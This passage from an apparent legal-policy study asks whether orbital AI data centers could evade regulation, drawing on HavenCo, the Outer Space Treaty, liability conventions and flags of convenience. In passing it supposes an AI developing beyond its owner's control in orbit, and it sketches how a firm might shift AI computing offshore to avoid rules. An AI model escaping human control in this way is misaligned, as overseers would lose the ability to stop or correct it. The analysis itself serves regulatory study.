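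The gambling sites had to set up a company in each country where they took payments, and they usually then rented servers there too. Lackey concluded that "sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks". Customers with less to hide could find a country where their material was legal. The Tibetan government in exile, an early HavenCo client, eventually used a hosting company in Arkansas. Professional criminals did not need HavenCo either, because they could rent servers with stolen credit cards.

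These findings cast doubt on the claim in JURIST that orbital data centers would be beyond the reach of subpoenas. A regulator who wants records does not need access to the satellite if the company that controls them has an office in the regulator's jurisdiction. Stopping a computation is harder, because the regulator must first learn that it is happening.

HavenCo's final troubles came from its hosts on Sealand, the Bates family. In 2002 the family refused to let it carry a film-streaming service, fearing that the United States would get Britain to put pressure on Sealand. Later that year, by Lackey's account, the family broke an agreement, shut him out and took over the company. Bates's son Michael disputes this and says that he had also put a great deal of work into HavenCo and received almost nothing. Lackey could have sued, but a foreign court would probably have ruled that Sealand was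 not a sovereign state, which would have destroyed the basis of the business. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

Other scholars had attributed HavenCo's failure to governments' power over banks and internet providers. Grimmelmann agrees that this played a part, but argues that HavenCo failed mainly because it had too little law. It needed someone to enforce its contracts, and it had chosen a place where one family made all the rules. By the same reasoning, a company that plans to put billions of dollars of chips in orbit should want a state with reliable courts, and those courts can also enforce laws against the company. This is a good argument that serious investors would not seek out a complete absence of law, but they might still be happy with a stable country that had reliable courts and no rules about AI.

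HavenCo is weaker evidence about enforcement, because no government ever made a determined effort to shut it down. It was a small, expensive service with a poor connection, and it might have failed even if every country had ignored it. If orbital computing becomes cheaper than computing on the ground, customers will have a reason to use it unrelated to the law. SpaceX also owns an AI developer, rockets and a communications network, so it would rely much less than HavenCo did on outside customers and suppliers.

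### Operators who stop answering

This leverage works through people, and some commenters who cite it admit that it has limits. The one who listed fines and sanctions agreed that if governments failed to negotiate for control of a data center before launch, they would need anti-satellite weapons to shut it down by force. Another accepted that legal threats would be useless if an AI were developing on its own in orbit and even its owner could not stop it, but thought AI regulation would probably be doomed by then "space or no space".

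That last step does not follow, because officials could still cut the power on the ground. The argument that operators have people and assets on Earth does not cover that case in orbit, because officials would have nobody to threaten.

An owner who is still in control might refuse to obey a court order. Grimmelmann notes that people with money hidden offshore can keep it there only as long as they are willing to sit in jail for contempt of court. Most give in eventually. But an executive who expected to have superintelligence within weeks might decide to wait in jail, and a court that took months to act would be too late.

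The argument also assumes that the home government wants to act, and Britain's dealings with Bates show that it may not. Bates was a British citizen who came ashore regularly and kept his boat in a British harbor. In August 1967 officials offered him £5,000 to leave Roughs Tower, and he asked for £90,000. Customs officers later refused to let his boat sail because it lacked a certificate of seaworthiness, but they quietly relented after Bates and his wife told reporters that their children were marooned on the tower. In 1968 prosecutors charged Bates and his son with firearms offenses after the son fired a pistol across the bow of a ship that was servicing a buoy. The court ruled that Parliament had never extended its jurisdiction that far offshore.

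Government lawyers then drafted a bill to retake the tower, but ministers never brought it to Parliament. At a meeting in November 1968, officials had recognized a small risk that someone would use the tower for an illegal activity they could not yet foresee. They decided that this did not justify force or a special law, since Bates was "doing no actual harm". HavenCo moved in 32 years later. Britain stood to gain only less trouble from leaving Bates alone. The American government depends on SpaceX to launch astronauts and military satellites, so it would have much stronger reasons to hold back.

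## Which state answers for a private spacecraft under Article VI

A government that depends on a company may hesitate to discipline it, but has more reason to act if other governments can hold it responsible for what the company does. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty gives them a basis for doing so by making states responsible for private space activities. Lawyers disagree about which state is responsible for a given spacecraft, and about whether that state is responsible for everything the company does or only for its own failure to supervise the company.

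### A compromise over private companies

In 1962, the Soviet Union proposed reserving all activity in space "solely and exclusively" for states, according to Capurso's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Private Space Activities*. The United States refused because it wanted to keep open the option of private activity. It did not expect companies to go into space soon, however, and was setting up a government-driven monopoly, Comsat, to handle satellite communications, according to von der Dunk (2011) in *The Origins of Authorisation*.

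Under the eventual compromise, companies could go into space as long as a state authorized them, supervised them and answered for them. Von der Dunk, a space lawyer at the University of Nebraska, calls this "private activity but public responsibility". The UN General Assembly adopted the compromise in a declaration in 1963, and the drafters of the 1967 treaty copied it almost word for word but changed one phrase. The declaration gave the duty of supervision to "the State concerned", which fairly clearly meant a state already responsible for the activity. The treaty gives it to "the appropriate State Party", without defining the term.

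In Capurso's account of the duty, authorization means that officials give a company permission it would otherwise lack, and supervision means that they set rules, monitor the company and enforce the rules. Each state can choose its own methods. A government that approved a satellite and then ignored it would be in breach, because Article VI requires "continuing" supervision. But Article VI does not list what officials must check.

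### The operator's state, the launching state or the state of registry

Suppose a Canadian company pays to launch a data center satellite from India on an Indian rocket, then operates the satellite from a control room in Luxembourg. Article VI makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", so which state is responsible depends partly on whose national activity this is.

Völkerrechtsblog's *129 words and the weight of worlds* describes the traditional reading, that "national activities" are those of a state's nationals. Canada would then answer for the satellite. Capurso objects that the drafters used the word "nationals" in Article IX and could have used it in Article VI if they had meant it. The traditional reading is also difficult in practice, because Canadian police have no power to enter a control room in Luxembourg.

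Some lawyers prefer the launching state, so that the same state supervises a satellite and pays for any damage it causes. In the example, India would then be responsible for a company it may have no further dealings with once the satellite separates from the rocket. Von der Dunk adds that the drafters attached liability to objects and responsibility to activities, and probably had a reason for using two different tests.

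The state of registry has a better claim, because Article VIII gives it jurisdiction and control over the satellite. But under the Registration Convention, in force since 1976, only a launching state can be the state of registry. Luxembourg, which has the control room, might not qualify. Von der Dunk advises launching states to insist on registering satellites themselves, so that they keep some legal control over objects whose damage they may have to pay for.

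Von der Dunk finds the most support for a broader reading, under which a state answers for any activity within its jurisdiction. Jurisdiction can come from territory, from the company's nationality or from registration. It makes sense to hold states responsible for what they have legal power to control, and both a UN resolution on satellite broadcasting and the Moon Agreement, which few states have joined, explicitly link responsibility to jurisdiction. On this reading, Luxembourg, Canada and the state of registry could all be responsible at once. Von der Dunk does not see this as a serious obstacle, because governments already deal with overlapping jurisdiction in other fields. This reading leaves open which of them must authorize the activity, since Article VI refers to a single appropriate state.

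Capurso argues that the appropriate state is the one whose territory contains the mission control center. A state can "assure" that a company obeys the law only if it can compel the company to obey, and the surest way to do that is to enter the place that sends commands to the satellite. Capurso uses a case from the 1960s to show that other kinds of power are weaker. Fruehauf, an American company, owned two-thirds of a French company that had agreed to supply equipment for trucks bound for China. The US Treasury ordered Fruehauf to stop the sale. The French directors went to a French court, which appointed an administrator to carry out the contract, and the Treasury withdrew its order.

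| Reading | Appropriate state in the example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality of the operator | Canada | Canada cannot enforce its orders in Luxembourg |
| Launching state | India, and perhaps Canada | India may have no contact with the operator after launch |
| State of registry | Whichever launching state registers the satellite | A state that controls the satellite but did not launch it may be unable to register it |
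| Any state with jurisdiction | Luxembourg, Canada and the state of registry | Article VI refers to one state |
| Location of mission control | Luxembourg | The company can change the answer by moving its control room |

National laws partly support Capurso's view. Of the almost 30 states that license private space activities, about 20 require a license to operate or control a space object. Japan, for example, requires one for anyone who controls a spacecraft from a facility in Japan. But many of these laws also cover a state's own nationals when they operate abroad. Capurso thinks this has little relevance to Article VI, though it fits von der Dunk's view that several states can be responsible.

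Capurso also seems to underestimate what a state can do without access to mission control. A Brazilian judge changed Starlink's behavior by freezing its accounts, although its satellites took no commands from Brazil. A firm with a large, mostly automated constellation could also spread its staff and backup control centers across several countries, and then Capurso's test might not identify a single state.

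This dispute rarely matters for the orbital data centers that companies have launched or announced. SpaceX is an American company that launches from American territory and has an American radio license, so the United States is the appropriate state for Starmind under any of these readings. China is in much the same position with the Three-Body constellation.

The dispute would matter more if one company's satellite carried another company's chips, as already happens with communications equipment. *State Responsibility for Non-State Actors in Times of War* (Gutzman, 2017) describes Intelsat-22, a satellite launched in 2012 for an American company with a parent in Luxembourg. The United States licensed the satellite, but Australia licensed a military radio aboard it. If the radio had been a rack of AI chips, each government could have expected the other to supervise the computing.

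### Everything a company does, or only a failure of care

States do not ordinarily answer for the misdeeds of private people. When Dutch football hooligans damaged a Bernini fountain in Rome in 2015, the Netherlands condemned them but had no duty to pay for repairs. A state is responsible for private conduct only in special circumstances, such as when it ordered the conduct or failed to take reasonable care to prevent the harm.

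Most space lawyers think Article VI is stricter. The most influential is Bin Cheng, a law professor in London, who read its first sentence as attributing private space activities to the state. Stotler (2025) writes that scholars have accepted Cheng's interpretation and that some national rules reflect it. In a 1998 passage that Capurso quotes, Cheng calls the result "direct responsibility", meant to ensure compliance with the treaty "without any loophole". Von der Dunk agrees, because Article VI draws no distinction between activities "carried on by governmental agencies or by non-governmental entities". In his view, the Soviet Union wanted a state to be responsible no matter who was acting, and Article VI gave it that.

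Capurso argues that Article VI requires only due care, because there would be no point in requiring a state to authorize and supervise a company if the state had to answer for everything the company did anyway. The argument is not decisive, because a law can require precautions and still impose responsibility when they fail. Many countries, for example, license nuclear power plants and also hold their operators liable for accidents regardless of fault.

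A better argument comes from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which gives states a "responsibility to ensure" that private mining on the deep seabed follows its rules. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that this requires states to make the best possible efforts, not to guarantee that every company complies. Article VI similarly makes states responsible "for assuring" that national activities conform to the treaty, but it also makes them responsible for the activities themselves, which the seabed provision does not. Capurso regards the seabed provision as a clearer statement of the same rule, but the extra clause in Article VI could equally mean that the space treaty imposes a stricter one.

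Capurso also thinks a due-care rule would produce better regulation, because a state could clear itself by showing that it had a good licensing system. Under direct responsibility, the state would have to answer for a company's violations even if it had supervised the company well. But that prospect would also give the state a strong reason to prevent violations. On balance, Cheng's reading fits the first sentence of Article VI better and remains the more widely accepted.

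Neither reading makes a state answerable just because a company does something dangerous. A state is responsible in this sense only if someone has breached an international obligation, and the space treaties do not restrict what a satellite computes. If a company ran a model that could help design biological weapons, another government would have to identify a rule of international law that the company or its supervising state had broken.

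On Capurso's reading, a complaining state could argue that the supervising state had been careless. International law requires more care for more dangerous activities, which would favor the complaint. But Capurso says the required care also depends on what other states do in practice. If no government examines the computing on the satellites it licenses, each can defend itself by pointing out that the others don't either.

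### Swarm Technologies

Capurso knows of only three cases in which a private company broke the terms of its government's authorization system. In the most blatant, the company launched satellites after its government had refused permission.

Swarm Technologies, a start-up in Menlo Park, California, applied to the FCC in 2017 to operate four tiny communications satellites called SpaceBEEs. The commission refused that December because it doubted that anyone could track objects so small. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'Move fast and break things,' satellite edition* (2018), Swarm put them on an Indian government rocket anyway. The satellites reached orbit on January 12, 2018. *FCC Reaches $900,000 Settlement in Unauthorized Satellite Launch Case*, from the American amateur radio association ARRL, reports that Swarm then exchanged signals with them from ground stations in Georgia for more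 than a week.

The commission opened an investigation in March, after news of the launch came out. In the order that settled the case, the FCC (2018) noted that Swarm had admitted the launch only after officials discovered it. In December 2018 Swarm agreed to pay a $900,000 penalty and follow a five-year compliance plan.

The commission had also suspended its approval for some larger SpaceBEEs, which probably threatened the business more than the fine did. It later relented, and GeekWire reported that three of them went into orbit with its approval in the same month as the settlement. Swarm raised $25 million soon after the penalty. Capurso says the company was in effect rewarded for its defiance, since the investment depended on having satellites in orbit.

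In Capurso's view, the United States met its obligations because it reviewed the application, refused it and punished the violation. No other government complained at the UN. Under Cheng's reading, the United States would have been responsible if the satellites had infringed another state's rights, even though it had forbidden the launch. The satellites apparently infringed no such rights, so the case does not settle which reading is correct.

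The Swarm case shows that a company could get foreign help to launch satellites its own government had rejected. The FCC was able to punish Swarm because the company had its offices and ground stations in the United States and would apply for future licenses there. But the penalty came 11 months after the launch, and an operator running a dangerous model could have finished what it set out to do by then.

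Capurso also clears Israel of blame for the microscopic animals aboard a private Moon lander that crashed in 2019, because an American sponsor had put them there secretly and Israeli officials could hardly have known. Under Capurso's reading, though not Cheng's, a company that sent a prohibited model to its satellite after the launch inspection might give its government the same excuse, at least if officials had no way to monitor the satellite later.

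### Debris on a house and an attack on a hospital

A state can owe compensation for some accidents even if nobody broke a rule. Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes launching states liable for damage their space objects cause, and the 1972 *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (the Liability Convention) supplies the details. It defines damage as death, injury or other harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. Liability is absolute for damage on the ground, meaning that no fault is required, but depends on fault for damage in space.

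Suppose an American company launches a data center satellite from Florida, and years later a piece of it falls on a house in Portugal. The United States is a launching state because the launch took place on its territory. Portugal would have to show that the fragment came from the satellite and caused the damage, but not that the company or the American government had been careless. The United States would owe enough to put the owner in the position they would have been in without the accident. If the owner were American, the Liability Convention would not apply, because it excludes damage to a launching state's own nationals.

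Suppose someone uses an AI model running on the same satellite to attack the computers of a Portuguese hospital, and a patient dies because doctors cannot see the medical records. The death counts as damage under the convention. The lost records might count as property, although the definition does not mention data. It is harder to determine whether the satellite caused the damage.

Portugal's lawyers could reasonably argue that the satellite caused the damage. The convention does not expressly require an impact, its definition of a space object includes component parts such as chips, and the attacker relied on those chips. But the satellite was working normally, and the harm came from what a person on the ground did with its output. If that counted as damage caused by a space object, a launching state would be absolutely liable for any crime that someone arranged over a satellite phone.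 It is hard to believe that governments agreed to this in 1972. The result would also depend on where the chips were, since the convention would not apply if someone used the same model in a building in Virginia to do the same harm.

The convention therefore probably covers the house but not the hospital. Ali's abstract in Legal Theory Blog supports this reading. It describes the existing treaties as built around a "physically defined model of space activity" and proposes a compensation fund that would cover more than physical damage.

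Portugal could still prosecute the attacker or support a lawsuit against the company. It could also accuse the United States of violating Article VI, but that would require proving a breach of international law, which a claim for the house would not. A failure of supervision also would not automatically make the United States liable under Article VII. *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, an entry in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law, notes that Article VII has no explicit connection with Article VI.

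It can be unclear which state is liable for damage. A state that "procures" a launch is a launching state, but lawyers disagree about whether a purchase by a private company counts as a purchase by its state. Inmarsat, a privatized company based in the United Kingdom, bought launches for satellites, but the United Kingdom did not consider itself a launching state for them. If such a satellite were launched from India and caused damage, the victims might have a claim only against India. Von der Dunk notes that the rule making states liable for launches from their territory long guaranteed that at least one state would be liable for any private launch. That guarantee became less certain when a consortium called Sea Launch began launching rockets from the high seas.

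### Collecting compensation

The Portuguese government would have to bring any claim under the Liability Convention for the owner of the house in Portugal, who could not bring one directly. It would do so through diplomatic channels, usually within a year of the accident or of identifying the launching state. It might decline if it valued good relations with the United States more than compensation for the house.

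If the two governments failed to agree within a year of Portugal submitting its evidence, either could demand a Claims Commission. Each would appoint one member, and they would choose a chair together. The United States could not block the process by refusing to take part, because the UN Secretary-General can appoint the chair, who can then decide the case alone. But the commission's decision would be binding only if both governments had agreed to that. Otherwise it would be a recommendation that they had to consider in good faith. No international court has automatic power to hear the dispute.

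The owner could sue in an American court instead, although Portugal could not pursue its own claim for the same damage while that suit was under way. This may be the better route for a private victim, because an American court can order an American company to pay.

Governments have rarely used the convention. The main precedent is Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor aboard, which broke up over northern Canada on January 24, 1978, and scattered debris across parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. In its statement of claim, reproduced in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981, copy kept by JAXA, the Japanese space agency), Canada said that all but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some of them lethally so. The Soviet Union had given no warning that the satellite was about to come down and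 was slow to answer questions about the reactor.

The search and cleanup lasted until October 1978 and cost Canada about C$14 million. In 1979 Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70 of this. *After the Fall*, an analysis in the McGill Law Journal, explains that the government left out costs it would have paid anyway, such as those of its personnel and equipment in normal use. Canada also asked for no interest. It argued that the radioactive debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use, and that the Soviet Union was absolutely liable.

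Talks did not begin for almost a year. After three rounds in 1980, the Soviet Union agreed in April 1981 to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and just over a fifth of the total cost. The case never reached a Claims Commission, and the settlement does not mention the convention or expressly acknowledge legal liability.

Cosmos 954 is encouraging in one respect, because the Soviet Union, a superpower, paid something even though no court could compel it to. But Canada had unusually good evidence. It had the fragments, one with Cyrillic lettering, and the Soviet Union admitted the satellite was its own. Portugal would find it much harder to prove that a particular satellite had run the model used against its hospital. Cosmos 954 was also a government satellite, so the case did not test what happens when a state has to pay for a private company's mistake.

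### Satellites that change hands in orbit

A company can also sell a satellite after launch to a buyer in a state that took no part in the launch. The original launching states remain liable for any damage the satellite causes, even though they may no longer have any practical control over it. As von der Dunk puts it, "once a launching state, always a launching state".

India launched the French Earth-imaging satellite SPOT-7 for Airbus in June 2014, and France registered it. That December, Airbus handed it over to Azerbaijan's space agency, which renamed it Azersky and operated it from a new control center in Azerbaijan. Azerbaijan registered the satellite and informed the UN, and France later removed it from the French register. Azerbaijan now supervises the satellite but is not a launching state, so a victim of falling debris would have to bring any Liability Convention claim against France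 or India.

The effect on jurisdiction is less clear. If registration gives a state jurisdiction under Article VIII, a state that takes over a satellite but cannot register it under the Registration Convention has a weak claim to jurisdiction. Capurso points out that under Article VIII a state of registry "shall retain" jurisdiction and control, which implies that it already had them. On this view, registration only declares a power that comes from controlling the satellite, and Azerbaijan was entitled to list Azersky to declare that power. France's decision to give up its own registration is consistent with this view.

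For Capurso, responsibility depends on a transfer of control rather than a change of ownership. In 2017 a Canadian company, MDA, agreed to buy DigitalGlobe, an American company with five imaging satellites, and planned to run them through an American subsidiary. If mission control stayed in the United States, Capurso's test would leave the United States responsible for the satellites despite their Canadian owner. Gutzman, discussing the same deal, thinks both Canada and the United States might be responsible.

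Capurso argues that under general international law, a state that takes over a satellite also becomes liable for the damage the satellite causes. A launching state that had to compensate a victim could then recover the money from the state in control. This would be fairer than leaving France to pay for a mistake made in Azerbaijan. Capurso acknowledges, however, that no dispute has tested the argument.

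An operator could use a sale to escape supervision. Suppose an American company sells its data center satellite to an affiliate in a country with looser rules and moves the control room there too. The United States would still be liable if the satellite crashed and caused damage on the ground, so it would have a reason to care whether the new operator could dispose of it safely. It would have much less reason to care what the satellite computed, because the Liability Convention probably does not cover harm from computing and the duty to supervise would have passed, at least in part, to the buyer's state.

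Governments can prevent such a sale if their law requires them to approve it first. France, Japan, Denmark and Luxembourg require approval, and an American operator needs the FCC's consent to transfer its radio license. Denmark and Luxembourg also require the buyer's state to agree to take over liability for damage, which protects them financially but does not control how the buyer uses the chips. In Azerbaijan and Finland, the seller only has to notify the authorities.

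## Flags of convenience at sea and in orbit

A company that sells its satellite to a foreign affiliate has to find a state willing to take over supervision. Shipowners have been able to choose among such states for about a century, and they can change flags quickly for a modest fee. People who expect satellite operators to shop for lenient law are usually thinking of shipowners. Shipping also shows how other countries can respond to a lenient flag.

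### How an open registry works

Many maritime countries reserve their flags for ships owned by their own citizens or companies, but an open registry accepts owners from anywhere. Taghdiri's 2013 law review article on space tourism, *Flags of Convenience and the Commercial Space Flight Industry*, traces flags of convenience to English merchants of the 16th century, who sailed under the Spanish flag to get around Spain's monopoly on trade with the West Indies. The modern version dates from the 1920s. In 1922 two American liners moved to Panama's flag so they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. An officer of the first American company to switch to Panama said another advantage was freedom from "boiler and hull inspections" and from rules on the crew's food and quarters. Owners also pay little tax and can hire cheaper crews from any country.

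The registry collects a fee when a ship joins and a tax on its tonnage every year. It needs little more than an office, which can be outside the flag country. Private companies in Virginia run the registries of Liberia and the Marshall Islands. Around 2000, ship registration brought Liberia's government roughly $18 million a year, a large share of its revenue at the time. A government with few other sources of income has a strong reason to keep shipowners happy.

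In 2009, according to Taghdiri, nearly 40% of the world's fleet flew the flags of Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands. At the start of 2024, according to UN figures, ships registered in Liberia made up about 17% of the fleet's carrying capacity, those in Panama 16% and those in the Marshall Islands 13%, or 46% together.

Governments tried to stop this by treaty. A 1958 convention on the high seas required a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, and required the state to effectively exercise jurisdiction and control over the ship. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea kept the requirement and added detailed duties, such as regular surveys by qualified inspectors. But neither treaty defines the link or penalizes its absence, and a 1986 treaty that would have defined it in terms of ownership and crew never came into force. A country that suspects a flag state of neglect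 can report the facts to that state, which must then investigate. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties, and gives other countries no grounds to reject a registration.

Von der Dunk (2012), in *Towards 'Flags of Convenience' in Space?*, concludes that the problem at sea persists, though nobody can measure how many accidents the genuine-link rules prevented. Accidents are also poor evidence that flags of convenience cause harm. Taghdiri's list of famous disasters under such flags includes the Exxon Valdez, which was an American ship. The Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, provides better evidence. It was working off Louisiana for BP under the flag of the Marshall Islands. A congressman pointed out that the US Coast Guard spent two to three weeks inspecting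 an American-flagged rig of that kind and four to eight hours on a foreign-flagged one. The rig's flag therefore reduced the inspection it got from American officials, even though it was working off the American coast.

### Inspection in port

Port state control improved matters more than the genuine link requirement did. A ship in a foreign port is subject to the law of the port's country, so officials there can board it, check it against international safety rules and detain it until the owner fixes what is wrong. In 1982, four years after the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz spilled its cargo on the coast of Brittany, 14 European countries agreed to coordinate these inspections under the Paris Memorandum, which other regions copied.

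The Paris members publish white, grey and black lists of flags, based on how often inspectors detained each flag's ships over the previous three years. Inspectors check ships from the black list more often than ships from the white list, and can ban a ship from the region after repeated detentions. Since delays cost owners money, a registry with a bad record loses customers, and the large open registries now compete partly on quality. Liberia and the Marshall Islands are on the white list, while Panama slipped to the grey list in 2023. The worst performers have included Cameroon, Comoros and Togo. About 4% of recent inspections in the Paris region ended in detention. A cheap flag therefore no longer implies a dangerous ship, although none of these registries requires shipowners to have any real connection with the country.

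Port inspections miss ships that avoid strict ports. Tankers that carry Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan oil in defiance of Western sanctions can load in one friendly port, unload in another and transfer cargo at sea in between. Under American pressure, Panama has struck hundreds of ships off its register since 2019. Many owners then moved to smaller registries, and some began flying the flags of countries where their ships weren't registered. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air counted 113 tankers in Russia's "shadow fleet" that flew a false flag at some point in the first nine months of 2025. Some had papers from websites posing as national registries.

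Flying a false flag is risky because a warship may board a vessel that has no nationality. In December 2025 American forces seized the tanker Skipper off Venezuela, and Guyana said the ship had been flying the Guyanese flag without permission. So pressure on respectable registries worked, but it drove the most determined owners out of the registry system, and stopping them then required naval force.

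### Two forecasts for space

Von der Dunk's 2012 article is the more careful of the two main studies that apply this history to space. Von der Dunk concludes that a spacecraft operator choosing between countries would look at the cost of accidents. A state that has to pay for damage by a private spacecraft will want to recover the money from the operator, and national laws differ on how much the operator must repay and on whom they cover. An operator could therefore, in theory, look for a low limit on repayment or a gap between two laws. The table gives some of the terms von der Dunk found.

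| Country | Most an operator had to repay the state, 2012 | Whom the licensing law covered |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The lowest of the calculated probable loss, the sum insurable at reasonable rates, and $500 million | For launches: anyone launching from American territory, and Americans launching elsewhere, with exceptions |
| Australia | The calculated probable loss, up to A$750 million | Launches from Australia and returns to it |
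| France | €50 million to €70 million per launch | Launches from French soil, and French operators anywhere |
| South Korea | 200 billion won, then about $175 million | Launches from South Korea, and launches elsewhere on Korean-owned rockets |
| United Kingdom | No fixed limit, with insurance usually set at about €60 million | British nationals only |

Von der Dunk did not think any of these laws created a flag of convenience. Their liability limits were roughly comparable, especially within Europe. A botched launch is most likely to hurt the country it took off from, which gives that country a reason to insist on safety. Launching states pay for private accidents, so carelessness harms their own treasuries, while the harm from a careless shipping registry falls mostly on other people. An operator that chose a country with no space law would also be taking a risk, because after a serious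 accident the government would use whatever general law it had to recover the money, and no license would limit what the operator owed.

Still, von der Dunk expected the danger to grow. More states were entering the business, and one might eventually accept some risk for quick income. Companies could increasingly launch from abroad, so it was possible that neither government would check a launch's safety. Sea Launch had already registered its floating platform and control ship in Liberia, although American licensing covered the launches. He proposed copying the genuine-link clause into space law and adding a duty to make operators comply with international space law. He argued that governments should do this early, before any country earned money from a flag of convenience and would fight to keep it.

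These reassuring arguments are all about physical damage. A state that registered an orbital data center would have to worry about where the satellite fell, but it would probably owe nothing for what the chips computed. Self-interest could therefore make it strict about debris but indifferent to AI. The proposed clause would do little to change that, because international space law has no rules on computing for the state to enforce, and the same words have accomplished little at sea.

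Taghdiri was more pessimistic, predicting that several countries might loosen their rules within a decade to attract space tourism companies, which would increase debris, pollution and danger to passengers. Articles VI and VII of the Outer Space Treaty make states responsible for their companies' activities in space, but Taghdiri thought some would ignore this because no court has compulsory jurisdiction and sanctions rarely work. Taghdiri cites the political scientist Robert Pape, who found only five successes in 115 cases of economic sanctions. That figure probably exaggerates the difficulty of making states comply, because Pape studied attempts to change policies that governments cared about deeply, whereas Panama gave up hundreds of ships with little resistance.

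As remedies, Taghdiri proposes UN inspections of spacecraft before launch, a space tribunal that would hear cases from individuals as well as states, and compulsory insurance. The inspections would best suit a regulator of orbital computing, since they would cover a mission's purpose as well as its hardware. But Taghdiri concedes that lenient states could decline to take part.

More than a decade later, the predicted migration has not happened. The two companies that have sold suborbital trips to tourists, Virgin Galactic and Blue Origin, flew them from New Mexico and Texas. They had little regulation to escape at home. Taghdiri expected the FAA to start regulating passenger safety in October 2015, but Congress has repeatedly postponed this, most recently to 2028. A company does not need a foreign flag if its own government is already lenient. The same may be true of orbital computing as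 long as the United States has no binding federal rules on AI models.

### How far a satellite resembles a ship

Changing flags is much harder for a satellite than for a ship. Only a launching state can register a satellite, launching states stay liable permanently, and transfers like the one from France to Azerbaijan are rare. Few countries can launch anything into orbit. A small state that wanted to sell its flag would have to become a launching state and accept open-ended liability for objects it could not inspect, while Liberia takes on no comparable burden when it registers a tanker. The small state would also have to charge enough to make the liability worthwhile.

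*Patent rights and flags of convenience in outer space*, a 2011 article in The Space Review by the lawyer Matthew Kleiman, describes a way around the first obstacle. A company could choose its flag by incorporating in the preferred country, which would then count as the state that procured the launch. This depends on the disputed view that a private purchase counts as a purchase by the company's state. Kleiman thought the problem was not yet immediate, because space companies were too conspicuous and the cost of entry was too high. Both conditions are weakening as launches become routine.

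Kleiman considers flags of convenience worse in space than at sea in one respect. A ship eventually delivers its cargo, which is then subject to the law of the destination. If a Panamanian ship brings goods that infringe an American patent to the United States, the patent owner can stop their sale there. A machine that stays in orbit has no destination, so only the law of its flag state can protect a patent it infringes.

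Orbital computing falls somewhere in between. The satellite stays in orbit, but it sends its output to customers on the ground, who live under some country's law. A government could ban the sale of a prohibited model's output, much as it stops infringing goods. This ban would be harder to enforce because customs officers can examine a crate, but nobody can tell from a few paragraphs of text which model wrote them or where. If the operator is the only customer, there may be no delivery to examine.

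Some satellite owners may prefer to register with a powerful country rather than a lenient one. The Space Review's *Taiwan's satellites* proposes that the United States register and take ownership of certain satellites it launches for Taiwan, so that China would have to interfere with American property to disable them. The model is the Reagan administration's decision to put Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag, which brought them naval escorts during the Iran-Iraq War. An operator with billions of dollars of chips in orbit has a similar reason to choose a government that others hesitate to provoke over a tiny country that could offer permissive law but no protection.

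### Filings through Tonga, Rwanda and Papua New Guinea

Satellite operators already choose which country files for their radio frequencies and, in high orbit, for their fixed positions above the equator. Any government can file with the International Telecommunication Union, and earlier filings have priority, so a company may want whichever government will file fastest.

Tonga was the first small state to make a business of claiming orbital positions and renting them out. Around 1990 it filed for 16 positions over the Pacific, far more than a kingdom of about 100,000 people could use. It filed on behalf of Tongasat, a company that an American entrepreneur had helped set up and that was majority-owned by a Tongan princess. Intelsat, then the intergovernmental organization that ran most international satellites, objected. Tonga ended up with six positions and rented them to foreign operators,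 reportedly for about $2 million a year each. It later had a dispute with Indonesia, which put a satellite into a position Tonga claimed. China gave Tonga about $50 million in connection with one of the positions, and in 2018 Tonga's Supreme Court ruled that the government had unlawfully passed much of the money on to Tongasat.

In 2021 Rwanda filed with the International Telecommunication Union for 327,320 satellites, many times the number then in orbit. The start-up behind the plan was E-Space, founded by Greg Wyler, who had earlier started the satellite internet company OneWeb. E-Space launched three test satellites in 2022. Since 2019 the union has set deadlines for large constellations, partly to discourage filings like this. An operator has seven years to put its first satellite to use, then two more to launch a tenth of the total. Rwanda would need to have 32,732 satellites in orbit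 by about 2030 to avoid losing the rights to most of the rest.

Papua New Guinea's filing led to a real system. AST SpaceMobile, a Texas company whose satellites connect directly to ordinary phones, filed through Papua New Guinea for a constellation of 243. In 2020 it asked the FCC for access to the American market on the basis of that filing. NASA warned that such large satellites could endanger its spacecraft in nearby orbits. The FCC took more than four years to approve the first five commercial satellites, in August 2024.

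In all three cases the companies wanted priority or scarce positions, and there is little sign that they were trying to avoid safety rules. The filings did not replace other governments' controls. AST SpaceMobile still had to satisfy the FCC because it wanted American customers, and its first five commercial satellites launched on a licensed American rocket. But the cases show that small governments will make filings for projects they could not supervise. A frequency filing is probably the easiest permission for an AI company to buy, but the company would need others as well.

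### Moving an American data center offshore

Suppose Congress bans American companies from running a certain kind of AI model, and a firm in California wants to run one in orbit. The firm picks a small country that belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and has a telecommunications regulator but no law on AI.

An AI firm could easily incorporate abroad, and Washington could not prevent it, but Congress could write the ban to cover foreign companies that Americans own or control, as American sanctions on Iran do. The firm might find a foreign court willing to resist, as the French directors did in the Fruehauf case, but only if it had real operations and local staff in that country. American founders and engineers would remain subject to American law wherever they worked. To escape American law completely, the firm would have to change its owners and most of its people.

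Restricting the chips would be a much better way to stop the project. The United States already requires licenses to export advanced chips to some countries, and could add this country to the list. The firm could still look for Chinese chips, or smuggle in the few it needed for a small system.

The firm would probably want to launch with SpaceX, but the FAA could reject the satellite in its payload review. A European, Indian or Japanese rocket would avoid that review, but a satellite built in the United States or containing controlled American parts would need export approval to reach the launch site. American rules effectively keep such parts off Chinese rockets. The country that provided the launch would also become liable for the satellite and might ask about its purpose. Its checks might not be thorough, since Swarm Technologies was able to launch four rejected satellites on an Indian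 rocket.

The firm's new host country would file for the radio frequencies, and the United States could object only on grounds such as interference. Von der Dunk notes that the American radio licensing law applies by territory and does not generally cover what Americans transmit from abroad. Much of the data might instead travel by laser links, which neither the International Telecommunication Union nor the FCC licenses, although the satellite would normally still use radio for commands.

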